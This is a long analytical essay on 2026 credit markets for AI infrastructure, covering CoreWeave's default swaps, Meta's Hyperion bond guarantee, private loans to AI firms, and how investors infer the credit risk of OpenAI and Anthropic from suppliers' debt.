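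On November 10, CoreWeave reported higher revenue than analysts had expected and raised its forecast for the year. Its shares, which had fallen more than 40% in a month, rose more than 7% in after-hours trading. Yet two weeks later its CDS price was about 50% higher than in mid-October. Investors in its debt evidently cared less about demand for computing than about whether CoreWeave could keep funding itself. The company also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). That spares noteholders a further supply of notes, but it may also have confirmed that such borrowing had become too expensive.

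### Why recovery is so uncertain

At a spread of 1,000 bp, lowering the assumed recovery rate from 40% to 20% cuts the implied five-year default probability from 57% to 46%. A fairly small disagreement about what CoreWeave's assets are worth can produce this gap. On the June 30 figures, unsecured noteholders would recover 40% if the assets fetched $25.4 billion and 20% if they fetched $22.1 billion, which is 13% less.

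Nobody can predict the resale value of so many AI chips to within 13%. A chip that loses value evenly over six years loses 17% of its purchase price a year, and a much better new model could make its value fall faster. Lenders would also probably be selling the chips when computing power was cheap, perhaps at the same time as lenders to other failed neoclouds. Similar conditions kept lenders' recoveries low in telecoms and shale.

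A good contract can be worth more than the chips. If a customer has promised to pay $3 an hour for a chip that now rents for $1, lenders will want to keep the contract going, and they lose little from the fall in chip prices as long as the customer can pay. That protection may be weakening. CoreWeave says its earlier term loans relied on contracts that lasted until the debt matured, whereas a $2.6 billion loan in 2026 allows shorter ones. CoreWeave presents this as a way to win more customers and higher margins, but part of the lenders' repayment could then depend on finding a new customer for used chips.

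CoreWeave's notes could still fall much further. At 77 to 81 cents on the dollar, they were worth far more than the bonds of AES and Calpine in 2002, which traded at about 30 cents. Someone who bought the 2031 notes at 81 cents would collect about 20 cents in interest over two years. If CoreWeave then defaulted and noteholders recovered 20 cents, the buyer would have about 40 cents, a loss of about half. If CoreWeave paid in full, the buyer would receive almost 149 cents in interest and principal by October 2031.

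Professional investors disagree about whether that is a good bet. 东方财富网 reports that in late November Robert Cohen of DoubleLine, a bond firm that had warned of an AI bubble, thought prices reflected the risks and AI debt was worth buying. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring, thought the debt was selling at a discount but that prices had not yet settled.

Earlier busts suggest that 72% is too high. Bond prices overstated defaults among distressed power companies, and among shale producers at the peak of the panic. Scaling 72% down by the same proportions gives 36–54%. Subtracting the long-run average premium of 80 bp from the CDS price instead gives 70%. Roughly even odds of default within five years seems a reasonable estimate for CoreWeave, with a wide margin of error.

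### How high yields can cause a default

CoreWeave still owes 9.75% a year on its 2031 notes when they trade at a 15% yield. The higher yield hurts CoreWeave when it needs to borrow again, because new lenders will want at least what they could earn by buying the old notes.

Suppose a neocloud owes $10 billion at 9.75%, and its chips earn $1.2 billion a year after running costs and depreciation. It pays $975 million in interest and makes a profit of $225 million. If it has to refinance at 15%, interest rises to $1.5 billion and it loses $300 million a year, even with the same chips and customers. Lenders' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. A lender can safely charge 9.75% if it expects the others to do the same, but if it expects them to charge 15%, it has good reason to demand that much or refuse to lend.

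David Royal, the investment chief at Thrivent, told MarketWatch of AI borrowers with short-term debt, "You can't refinance it at 15%." CoreWeave's recent notes do not fall due until 2031 and 2032, so it needs money for growth more urgently than money to refinance them. On June 30 it had $10 billion of undrawn loans, which would have lasted less than six months at the rate it was using cash in the first half. New secured loans and customers' advance payments give it more time. It could also buy fewer chips, but then it could not deliver the computing power it has already sold, and would lose revenue it needs to repay its debts.

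This process is slower than the collateral calls that brought down NRG in 2002, and it can reverse, as it did when AES and Calpine refinanced. CoreWeave can evidently still borrow against a contract with a customer as strong as Meta. If it relies on such loans, it will be less likely to default soon, but its noteholders may recover less if it does. These effects move the spread in opposite directions, so the CDS price could stay much the same while both the chance of default and the likely loss changed.

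The feedback also makes the forecast harder to judge afterwards. If CoreWeave defaults because nobody will lend to it at a rate it can afford, the high yields of late 2026 will look like an accurate forecast, even though they helped cause the default.

### The company's answer

CoreWeave responded to the October selling by telling MarketWatch that its backlog, the future revenue it has under contract, "more than supports all of our debt obligations". Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, wrote to staff that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally", according to Phillips and Peck.

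The backlog was $104 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026), or about three times the debt in the June accounts. By late November, the reported figure was roughly $132.5 billion. But revenue has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff before any of it reaches lenders, and part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave delivering capacity it does not yet have.

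CoreWeave's answer is convincing for chips that are already running under contract with a solvent customer. For data centres it has yet to fill, the argument assumes that the company will find the money to buy the chips, which its lenders doubt. A growing backlog doesn't remove that doubt, since each new contract adds to what CoreWeave must spend. 中财网 reports that some analysts think the funding worries are overdone, because customers are paying more in advance and CoreWeave will need less outside capital over time. If they are right, CoreWeave should borrow less in 2027.

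### Calm in the rest of the junk market

The average American junk bond hardly reacted. Its spread was 316 bp on October 13, according to MarketWatch, about a third of CoreWeave's. The average yield reached an 18-month high of 8.41% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), but spreads were so narrow that Treasury yields accounted for most of it.

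Only the weakest borrowers were in trouble. The average spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale, rose from 904 bp in early May to 1,267 bp on October 13. If CCC bonds made up a tenth of an index, that 363 bp rise would add only 36 bp to the index's average spread, which would be easy to miss.

CoreWeave's 2032 notes are rated B1 by Moody's and B by S&P, both above CCC. "They're rated higher but they're trading more like triple-C," said Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones. The notes' spread was somewhat below the CCC average in mid-October, but the CDS price on November 25 was well above it. The ratings are a weak reason to dismiss these prices, because the shale producer Whiting was also rated B1 on average the day before it filed for bankruptcy.

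The narrow average spread is weak evidence that the trouble will stay contained. It was almost the same in June 2014, at about 320 bp, just before the shale bust. Lenders were then charging energy companies only about 10 bp more than other junk borrowers. By October 2026 they were charging CoreWeave about 700 bp more, so this time they had at least identified a weak borrower, although many of them had lent to it only months earlier.

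The trouble could spread. 虎嗅网 puts the total interest-bearing debt of neoclouds such as Nebius, IREN and TeraWulf at more than $58.9 billion, and those companies too need to keep borrowing. Index funds also hold CoreWeave's notes. F/m Investments, which runs one of those funds, said in October that it was reassessing its exposure to AI infrastructure. By November 25, the cost of insuring against defaults in an index of investment-grade American companies had risen to its highest since March 31.

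## Meta's Hyperion and private loans: debt that rarely trades

When lenders worry about Oracle or CoreWeave, outsiders can see it within hours in bond and CDS prices. They can learn less from much other AI debt, because a few large investors hold it and seldom sell. The biggest example is the $27.3 billion of bonds that pay for Hyperion, Meta's data-centre campus in Louisiana. The bonds' price depends far more on Meta's promises than on whether the campus turns out to be worth what it cost. Private loans usually have no market price.

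### Who pays for Hyperion

Meta (2025) announced on October 21, 2025 that it had formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. The Blue Owl funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The buildings, with their power, cooling and network connections, should cost about $27 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

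The Blue Owl side raised its money through a project vehicle called Beignet Investor. According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025), the vehicle raised over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, so lenders supplied more than nine-tenths of the total. The vehicle's 80% share of the construction cost is $21.6 billion. Most of the remaining money presumably covers interest, about $1.8 billion a year, until Meta starts paying rent in 2029.

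Meta will rent the whole campus, but it has committed to only four years at a time. Its accounts for the first quarter of 2026 list an initial commitment of $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The bonds run until 2049, so a four-year lease would be poor security for them if Meta could leave in 2033 without owing anything more.

Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it has to pay the difference between the property's guaranteed value and its value at that time. The guaranteed values total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee "made all the difference" in getting lenders to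 compete for the deal.

Meta also took on much of the construction risk. *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that summarises S&P's analysis, says Meta must pay rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, in return for later credits, and must cover costs beyond 105% of the budget. CoreWeave's lenders are also preparing a loan backed by a Meta contract, but they get less protection from it. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that CoreWeave's filed contracts require a customer to pay only if CoreWeave delivers.

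S&P rated the Hyperion bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own AA-.

### How the campus could fail and the bonds still pay

Suppose that by 2033 AI needs much less computing power than Meta expected, and Meta lets all its Hyperion leases lapse after four years. Suppose also, using invented figures, that rent has reduced the debt to $24 billion, the guaranteed value has declined to $25 billion, and valuers think the empty campus is worth $5 billion. Meta would owe the venture the $20 billion difference between the guaranteed value and the campus's value. That payment, plus $5 billion from selling the campus, would be enough to repay the bondholders in full.

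If the campus were worth only $1 billion, Meta would owe $24 billion, leaving the venture with the guaranteed $25 billion. Meta's payment would cover any other shortfall in the same way, so as long as Meta pays, bondholders have little reason to care what the campus is worth.

In this scenario, Meta has lost $20 billion and the Blue Owl funds have lost most of their equity, but bondholders have received every payment, so anyone who judged Hyperion by its bonds would think it had succeeded.

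Meta could probably afford the bill. It earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and nearly all its revenue came from advertising, which does not depend on renting out computing power. But a collapse in demand for AI would affect its other commitments at the same time, because if Meta leaves one campus because it needs less computing power, it may well leave the others too. At the end of March 2026, Meta had signed about $183 billion of leases that had not yet started. It has since given a similar guarantee, with a threshold of about $13 billion, for a campus in El Paso, Texas, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*.

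The guarantee also has gaps. It pays the shortfall against an estimated value, so if valuers estimate $5 billion and the best buyer offers $2 billion, the bondholders in the example are $2 billion short. S&P found another gap in the El Paso deal, where Meta can end the lease without penalty if a severe accident delays the project by more than 18 months, and bondholders have no direct claim on the buildings, according to 赵 in *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*. An S&P analyst called the El Paso deal almost a copy of Hyperion, so Hyperion's lenders probably bear a similar risk. They could therefore lose more from a fire during an AI boom than from a bust.

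### What the spread measured

The Hyperion bonds first sold at about 225 bp over Treasuries. Two weeks later, Meta sold thirty-year bonds in its own name at 98 bp. If investors recover 40% after a default, these spreads imply five-year default probabilities of 17% for Hyperion and 8% for Meta, even though both debts depend mainly on whether Meta can pay. Accidents and disputed valuations might justify some of the difference, but S&P thought the extra risk warranted a credit rating only one notch lower.

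The bonds' first days of trading make default risk an even less likely explanation. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) notes that their price rose by about ten points. A rise that large lowers the yield by 0.8 to 1 percentage point, depending on how fast the vehicle repays the principal. Neither Meta nor the campus had changed enough to explain it. The first buyers had evidently received a large discount for taking on an enormous, unfamiliar deal.

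| Date | Price of the Hyperion bonds | Spread over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| At issue, October 2025 | 100 | about 225 bp |
| When trading began | about 110 | roughly 125–145 bp |
| Late July 2026 | about 96 | roughly 225–240 bp |

The last two spreads are estimates. The July estimate is based on the El Paso bond sale. 李, in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, reports that the new bonds yielded about 7.5%, or 275 bp over Treasuries, and that the Hyperion bonds were trading about 50 bp tighter that day. 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026) puts the spread on the new bonds at 287.5 bp.

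Treasury yields had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points since October, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in price from 100 to 96. The real change is in the spread, which has widened by around 90 bp since trading began. Meta's own bond spreads stayed fairly flat over much the same period, so most of that widening probably came from something other than fear that Meta would default.

A simpler explanation is that investors had too many similar bonds to choose from. AI companies had sold about $270 billion of new bonds by early July, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to Bank of America figures cited by 李. Meta's executives had also told bankers they might need hundreds of billions of dollars more. Investors had little reason to pay full price for a Hyperion bond when an almost identical one from El Paso was about to offer a higher yield. Orders for the El Paso bonds were only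 1.6 times the amount on sale. Orders were more than four times the amount on sale when Meta borrowed $30 billion in its own name in October 2025, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*. By September, buyers of highly rated bonds were wary of AI issuers generally but still bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

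The price also rests on fairly few trades. Pimco, a bond manager, took $18 billion of the Hyperion bonds, according to longportapp.cn, and Fortune reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Other investors bought the rest, about a quarter of the total.

Bond prices do distinguish between tenants. In September 2026, companies linked to Blue Owl sold $1.1 billion of bonds for a data centre in Virginia that CoreWeave has leased in full for 15 years. 华尔街见闻's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (2026) reports a yield of 9.25%, about 270 bp above the average for bonds with the same BB- rating. S&P named the reliance on one junk-rated tenant as a key risk. The El Paso bonds, also for a single-tenant building, yielded about 1.75 percentage points less, even though they mature much later, which usually raises a bond's yield. This order is sensible on the ranking test, but it ranks the tenants, Meta and CoreWeave,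 rather than the data centres.

Having Meta as a tenant doesn't remove every risk for lenders, however. CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions that same month, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. At Hyperion, Meta carries much of the risk that CleanSpark's lenders face.

Meta's accounts could give a better warning about the campus than the bonds do. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. If it records one, that would suggest that it may leave and that the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value. Meta keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet because, it says, it does not control the decisions that most affect the venture's results. IFR reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but flagged it as an especially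 difficult judgement. Meta puts its maximum exposure to the venture at $46 billion and has $58.8 billion of long-term bonds on its balance sheet, so anyone who judges Meta's own spread against its reported debt alone leaves out a large exposure.

### Do private lenders charge AI firms more?

The initial interest rate on a private loan is often the only price an outsider can study. Aldasoro and colleagues compared these rates. They counted a borrower as an AI firm if PitchBook, a data company, listed it under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". Using that definition, they put private loans to AI firms at over $200 billion, almost 8% of all private loans.

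AI firms paid a spread of 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. The two groups' loans had similar maturities (4.7 and 4.8 years) and were secured about as often (46% and 48%), but the AI loans were nearly twice as large on average. The difference in spreads remained insignificant after Aldasoro and colleagues adjusted for loan terms and for borrower characteristics such as age and location.

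They contrast this with the stock market, where AI companies' shares are priced for exceptional profits. They suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk of AI investments or shareholders are overestimating the cash those investments will bring in.

An average spread and a very high share price could also both be right, because lenders and shareholders care about different outcomes. Suppose an ordinary company and an AI company each owe $100 and have a 5% chance of ending up worth only $40. Otherwise, the ordinary company will be worth $200 and the AI company $1,000. The lender's expected loss is $3 on either loan, so both should pay the same spread, but the AI company's shares are worth nine times as much.

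The definition of an AI firm may also be too broad to show whether lenders charge compute builders more. "Cloud Tech" could cover both a company that sells payroll software over the internet and one that builds data centres. Suppose a tenth of the loans went to compute builders at 7.1 points and the rest to ordinary software companies at 6.1. The average would be 6.2, the figure Aldasoro and colleagues found, even though lenders were charging the builders a full point more.

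The size of the loans supports this objection. The average AI loan was $169 million, and Hyperion's debt alone is about 160 times as large. Most borrowers in the sample must be much smaller than the companies whose AI debt worries people. They are also mostly different companies from the listed giants whose share prices look so high, so comparing debt with shares partly means comparing different firms. Investors have sometimes charged much more when a borrower clearly depends on AI, as with CoreWeave's data centre in Virginia.

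That makes the third explanation the most convincing of the three, but lenders may still be undercharging compute builders. If the definition is too broad, it cannot show whether they charge enough. A better test would separate loans to data-centre builders from loans to software companies and compare each group with borrowers that have similar debts and earnings.

### Loans that managers value themselves

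The manager of a lending fund has to estimate what each loan is worth, usually every quarter and often with help from a valuation firm. The usual method is to discount the remaining payments at the interest rate a similar new loan would pay. A three-year loan of $100 at 10% interest is worth about $95 if similar loans now pay 12%, and about $89 if they pay 15%. When no similar borrower has taken out a loan recently, a manager can defend either value.

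Such values tend to move late, partly because managers base them on the last few deals, and in a panic there are hardly any new ones. Managers also have little reason to mark a loan down while the borrower is still paying interest, and a struggling borrower can sometimes get permission to add its interest to the debt instead of paying it. Managers may also dislike reporting losses to investors whose money they hope to keep.

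A cautious manager might move a loan's reported value only halfway to its true value each quarter. If the true value drops from $100 to $80, the fund will report $90, then $85, then $82.50, so after nine months the accounts still don't show the whole loss. Outsiders could at least see the bonds of telecom and shale borrowers collapse. A private fund's own valuations are bound to do worse than bond prices on the timing test.

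The share prices of listed lenders give a faster indication of what private loans are worth. In the United States, many of these lenders are business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend mainly to mid-sized companies. Suppose a listed BDC reports loans worth $100 and owes $50, which leaves $50 for shareholders. If its shares trade for a total of $40, investors are in effect valuing the loans at $90. The discount is only a rough measure because investors may also object to high fees or expect lower interest income.

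Withdrawals are another clue. Some private credit funds let investors leave at the reported value, within limits that are often about 5% of the fund per quarter. If 100 investors each have a reported $100 in a fund whose loans are really worth $80 per investor, and five of them withdraw their $100, the other 95 are left with about $79 each. An investor who suspects that the reported value is stale and too high therefore has a good reason to leave before the others do.

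A surge in withdrawal requests from a fund is ambiguous evidence of distress. Investors may need cash for unrelated reasons, and when a fund reaches its withdrawal limit, its figures show only how much it paid out unless it also publishes the requests it turned down.

### A second test, on software loans

*AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS bulletin from July, looked at a different risk, the threat AI poses to software firms that borrow from BDCs. It found that BDCs had lent these firms about $115 billion, around a fifth of all their lending. The firms' future revenue has become harder to predict because generative AI might help other companies write their own software or let new rivals undercut existing ones. So far, the bulletin found, neither the BDCs nor the investors who buy their shares had priced lending to software firms any differently.

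This lack of a difference is harder to dismiss. Software is a narrower category than PitchBook's three combined, although it still includes both vulnerable and safe companies. Shareholders can sell on any trading day, so stale valuations can't explain why they didn't react. Either they think the loans are safe, which is possible because many are secured and BDCs have little debt of their own, or they and the lenders are overlooking the same risk.

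Spreads had also narrowed recently, which leaves BDCs less income to absorb losses.

Some companies may well count as AI firms in the January study and as potential victims of AI in the July one. An online software company could be both, which is one more reason to doubt that "AI borrower" describes a single kind of risk. A fund that lends to both data-centre builders and software companies may even be safer for it, because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt the builders, while rapid progress in AI would threaten the software companies.

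### How fragile are the lenders?

The average private credit fund has only about 5% of its loans in AI firms, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. If half of those loans defaulted and the fund recovered 20% of what it was owed on them, it would lose 2% of its portfolio, which would be a bad year but not a disaster.

Some funds may be much more exposed than the average. Only about a fifth of funds lend to AI firms. If the 5% average includes the funds with no AI loans, the rest have an average of about a quarter of their loans in AI, and the same defaults would cost them 10% of the value of their loans. A fund that had borrowed $50 for every $100 of loans would then lose 20% of its investors' money. Outsiders would need each fund's list of loans to know which funds are this exposed. BDCs publish these lists, but many private funds show them only to their own investors.

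The share price of a firm like Blue Owl is a limited guide to losses in its funds, because the firm earns fees for managing other people's money, and the funds' investors bear most of the losses when loans go bad. Its shares may fall because shareholders expect lower fees, long before anyone knows how much the funds have lost, or they may hold up while a particular fund fails.

Insurers are among those investors. BIS officials warned in March 2026 that vehicles like Hyperion's were increasing insurers' exposure to the hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). Insurers can usually hold a bond until it matures because most of their policyholders won't ask for their money at once, so forced sales are less likely. But American life insurers generally record healthy bonds at cost rather than market value, so a drop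 in the price of Hyperion's bonds may never appear in their accounts.

Banks that lend to private credit funds lose money only after the funds' investors do. A bank that lends a fund $50 against $100 of loans gets its money back unless the loans lose more than half their value. The bank can still hurt others if it refuses to renew the fund's credit line and the fund has to sell loans that rarely trade. The BIS lists such refinancing pressure, along with calls on guarantees, among the ways a shock could spread. Some banks, including Oracle's lenders, hedge their data-centre loans by buying CDS on the tenant, but that insurance pays nothing if a fund fails while the tenant keeps paying its debts.

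## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: reading developers through other firms' debt

Much of compute builders' debt depends on a few customers, above all OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI has no bonds for worried investors to sell, so they sell the debt of companies that depend on it or buy insurance on that debt. Analysts then try to infer OpenAI's credit risk from those prices, which takes more guesswork than it appears to.

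### What OpenAI and Anthropic owe

OpenAI (2026) said in March that it had raised $122 billion from investors and had not drawn on its credit line of about $4.7 billion. By that summer it reportedly still had no debt but had $665 billion of commitments, according to Augment's *OpenAI*. That is about 13 times its yearly revenue at the pace of late 2026.

The debt is on other companies' books. By November 2025, OpenAI's partners had borrowed about $100 billion in deals tied to the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt* quotes a senior OpenAI executive describing the strategy as using "other people's balance sheets".

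A CDS insures against default on a company's debt, and an undrawn credit line creates no debt to default on. *AI has taken over the CDS market* (St. Clair, 2026) attributes the recent surge in CDS trading to a few companies: Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. There is no sign of an active CDS on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has borrowed more, but mostly in forms that outsiders cannot trade.

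| Debt | Amount | Whose credit lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Notes to Broadcom in place of chip rent | Up to $42 billion | Anthropic |
| Chip-lease debt with a Broadcom guarantee | About $30 billion | Mainly Broadcom |
| Chip-lease debt without the guarantee | $4.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Planned second round of chip-lease debt | $36 billion | Same design as the first |

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary rents chips from Broadcom, a chip designer, and that Anthropic can pay the quarterly rent with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If a note ran for five years, $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. Anthropic would owe no cash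 interest during those years, so, as with the fibre builders' discount notes, it could not miss an interest payment.

The 9% rate probably overstates Anthropic's default risk. If comparable Treasuries yielded about 4.4%, the spread was 460 bp, which implies a 32% chance of default within five years. That is hard to believe of a company with $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to figures from its stock market filing cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The rate is also only one term of a larger deal with Broadcom, which sells the chips as well and so could accept a lower rent in return for higher interest.

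The chip-lease debt belongs to separate vehicles that buy chips designed by Google and lease them to Anthropic. Forkast puts this debt at $71 billion, a figure that seems to include the planned second round. Because Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' value, the safest notes depend on Broadcom's credit, much as Hyperion's bonds depend on Meta's.

The $4.6 billion of notes without that guarantee are the closest thing to a pure Anthropic bond. But Semafor reported that Anthropic resisted giving prospective lenders detailed accounts, and that some declined to lend for that reason. The price the remaining lenders accepted therefore partly reflected how little they knew. Anthropic's accounts became public only on October 26, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

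The same filing reports a large loss that was unrelated to distress. Anthropic had financed itself partly with convertible notes, including $8 billion from Amazon by May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). As Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did the shares it owed noteholders, and under accounting rules it had to record the increase as a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz treats those notes as effectively already converted.

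### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, since February 2026. SpaceX does have traded bonds and a CDS. Insuring its debt for five years cost a record 296 bp on November 25, according to Duprey (2026), in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*. At 40% recovery, that implies a 22% chance of default.

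SpaceX's reported finances look much stronger than that. Its first results as a listed company showed $93.5 billion of cash against $65.5 billion of total liabilities, and its rating was still investment grade in November. But it has borrowed more since then, and it spent $18.4 billion on capital investment in the quarter those results covered.

SpaceX's borrowing costs have risen. It paid up to 6.65% on its first corporate bonds and up to 8.75% on $40 billion of private credit arranged in October. In *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, Hoffman (2026) attributes the difference to AI. Some of it probably has other causes, because private loans usually cost more than bonds, and Treasury yields rose that autumn.

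Politics also affects the price. SpaceX's CDS had hit an earlier record around November 6, after the US midterm elections. Investors feared tighter AI regulation, and observers warned that the Democrats' victory could bring Musk more scrutiny and obstruct an expected merger with Tesla, according to 第一财经's *在科技股引发的信贷下滑中，SpaceX违约风险创历史新高* (2026).

Even the part of SpaceX's CDS price that reflects AI may have little to do with Grok. 第一财经 reports that SpaceX's AI revenue comes mainly from renting out computing power. One customer is Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, or $37.5 billion in total from December 2026. SpaceX's CDS therefore covers a company that owns one AI developer and depends on another. If Grok failed, SpaceX could close it and rent its chips to a rival, which might leave SpaceX's bondholders better off.

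### Three substitutes for OpenAI

To assess OpenAI, investors mainly watch the debt of SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company run by Masayoshi Son, is OpenAI's largest outside investor apart from Microsoft, OpenAI's long-term partner.

| Company | Link to OpenAI | Five-year CDS | Implied five-year default probability | Other influences on the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
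| SoftBank | $64.6 billion invested, about 13% of the shares | 585 bp, December 4 | 39% | Its other AI investments and its own borrowing |
| Oracle | Sales contract originally worth over $300 billion | 385 bp, December 4 | 27% | Construction delays, hedging by banks |
| CoreWeave | One of several large customers | 1,314 bp, November 25 | 67% | Interest costs, other customers |

SoftBank's CDS rose fastest in the autumn. It cost 424 bp in mid-October, according to KSL, and passed 500 bp on November 25. By early on December 5, Tokyo time, it had reached about 585 bp, the highest since August 2009, according to *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls* (Faisal, 2026).

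SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September, before it invested another $10 billion in October. It had borrowed much of the money it invested in OpenAI, including $10 billion secured on the stake itself. *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (袁, 2026) reports that SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio, its net debt divided by the value of its investments, was 13% in June, well below the company's limit of 25%. But SoftBank raised a record $56.5 billion from loans and bonds over the next three months.

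A company like SoftBank with $300 billion of investments, including $100 billion in OpenAI, and $39 billion of net debt would have net debt equal to 13% of its investments. If OpenAI became worthless, that ratio would rise to 19.5%, still within the limit. If the other investments also lost half their value, it would rise to 39%. SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm and has borrowed against those shares, so both losses could easily happen together. The analyst David Gibson compared SoftBank to a roulette player who used to bet on many numbers and now bets only on red or black.

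Oracle's link to OpenAI is a sales contract. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%* reports that it was originally worth over $300 billion. That is about half of the revenue Oracle's customers have contracted for. S&P named OpenAI as a credit risk when it downgraded Oracle in July, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. CoreWeave's debt is the worst of the three as a guide to developers' credit, because its interest bill would worry lenders whoever its customers were.

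SoftBank loses when OpenAI's shares fall in value, even if OpenAI pays all its bills. The risk to Oracle is that OpenAI will buy less computing power, which could happen while those shares are doing well.

### The reaction on December 4, 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's goal for the fourth quarter. US technology shares then fell, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

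Oracle's five-year CDS rose from about 364 to 385 bp. BriefTea reports that Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and that the yield on its 2036 bonds reached a record 8.91%. SoftBank's shares fell 8.2% in Tokyo. The spread on a bond SoftBank sold to individual investors in September reached about 236 bp over Japanese government bonds, the widest since the bond was issued.

An event study is meant to isolate the effect of one piece of news by comparing companies exposed to it with similar companies that are not. If an unexposed BBB- borrower's CDS had risen by 5 bp on December 4, only 16 bp of Oracle's 21 bp rise could be due to OpenAI. The comparison matters because other news came out that day, including a report that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November.

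SoftBank's shares provide a cleaner test because Tokyo closed hours before the American jobs figures came out, so those figures cannot have moved them. The shares had been up as much as 15% that day, but they turned down as the OpenAI report spread and fell about 20% from the day's peak. That fall doesn't show how much the report moved SoftBank's CDS, which rose by about 85 bp between November 25 and December 4. It's unclear how much of that rise came on the last day.

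Oracle's 21 bp rise on December 4 was not unusual for that autumn. It was smaller than the 26 bp overnight jump in October and only slightly larger than the 17 bp rise on November 25, so size alone does not distinguish it from the moves on other bad days.

Earlier scares make a connection with OpenAI more convincing. On April 28, after a report that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and sales, Oracle's bond spreads widened and its CDS rose sharply. The notes of SoftBank and CoreWeave were among the biggest losers in the American junk market, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Most other junk borrowers have much less to do with OpenAI, so this is a rough version of the missing comparison. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion investors had heard. Oracle's shares fell more than 5% that day and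 CoreWeave's nearly 8%, while the Nasdaq 100 index fell 1.4%, according to 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026).

Because of the October report, investors already knew the $50 billion figure by December, and learned only that revenue had stopped growing. 信報財經新聞 notes that this posed little risk to Oracle's sales over the next 12 months but raised doubts about its target of $225 billion for fiscal 2030. Five-year protection bought in December 2026 covers fiscal 2030.

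Together, the three episodes are good evidence that investors connect these companies' debt with OpenAI's revenue, but they cannot show how likely investors think OpenAI is to fail.

### From a supplier's price to a developer's odds

There is a simple formula for working back from a supplier to a developer. Write S for the supplier's probability of default within five years and D for the developer's probability of failing. Write a for the supplier's probability of default if the developer fails, and b for its probability of default if the developer does not. Then

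S = D × a + (1 − D) × b, and therefore D = (S − b) / (a − b).

The supplier's default probability, S, is an average of a and b, weighted by the developer's chance of failing. Oracle's CDS in December implied S = 27%, but a and b have to come from other sources.

| Supplier's default probability if the developer fails (a) | If it does not (b) | Developer's chance of failing (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 34% |
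| 90% | 10% | 21% |
| 60% | 20% | 18% |

All three rows fit the same price. In the second row, OpenAI's failure would do more damage, so a smaller chance of it is enough to explain Oracle's 27%. In the third, Oracle has more problems of its own, such as late power lines, so OpenAI accounts for less of the risk.

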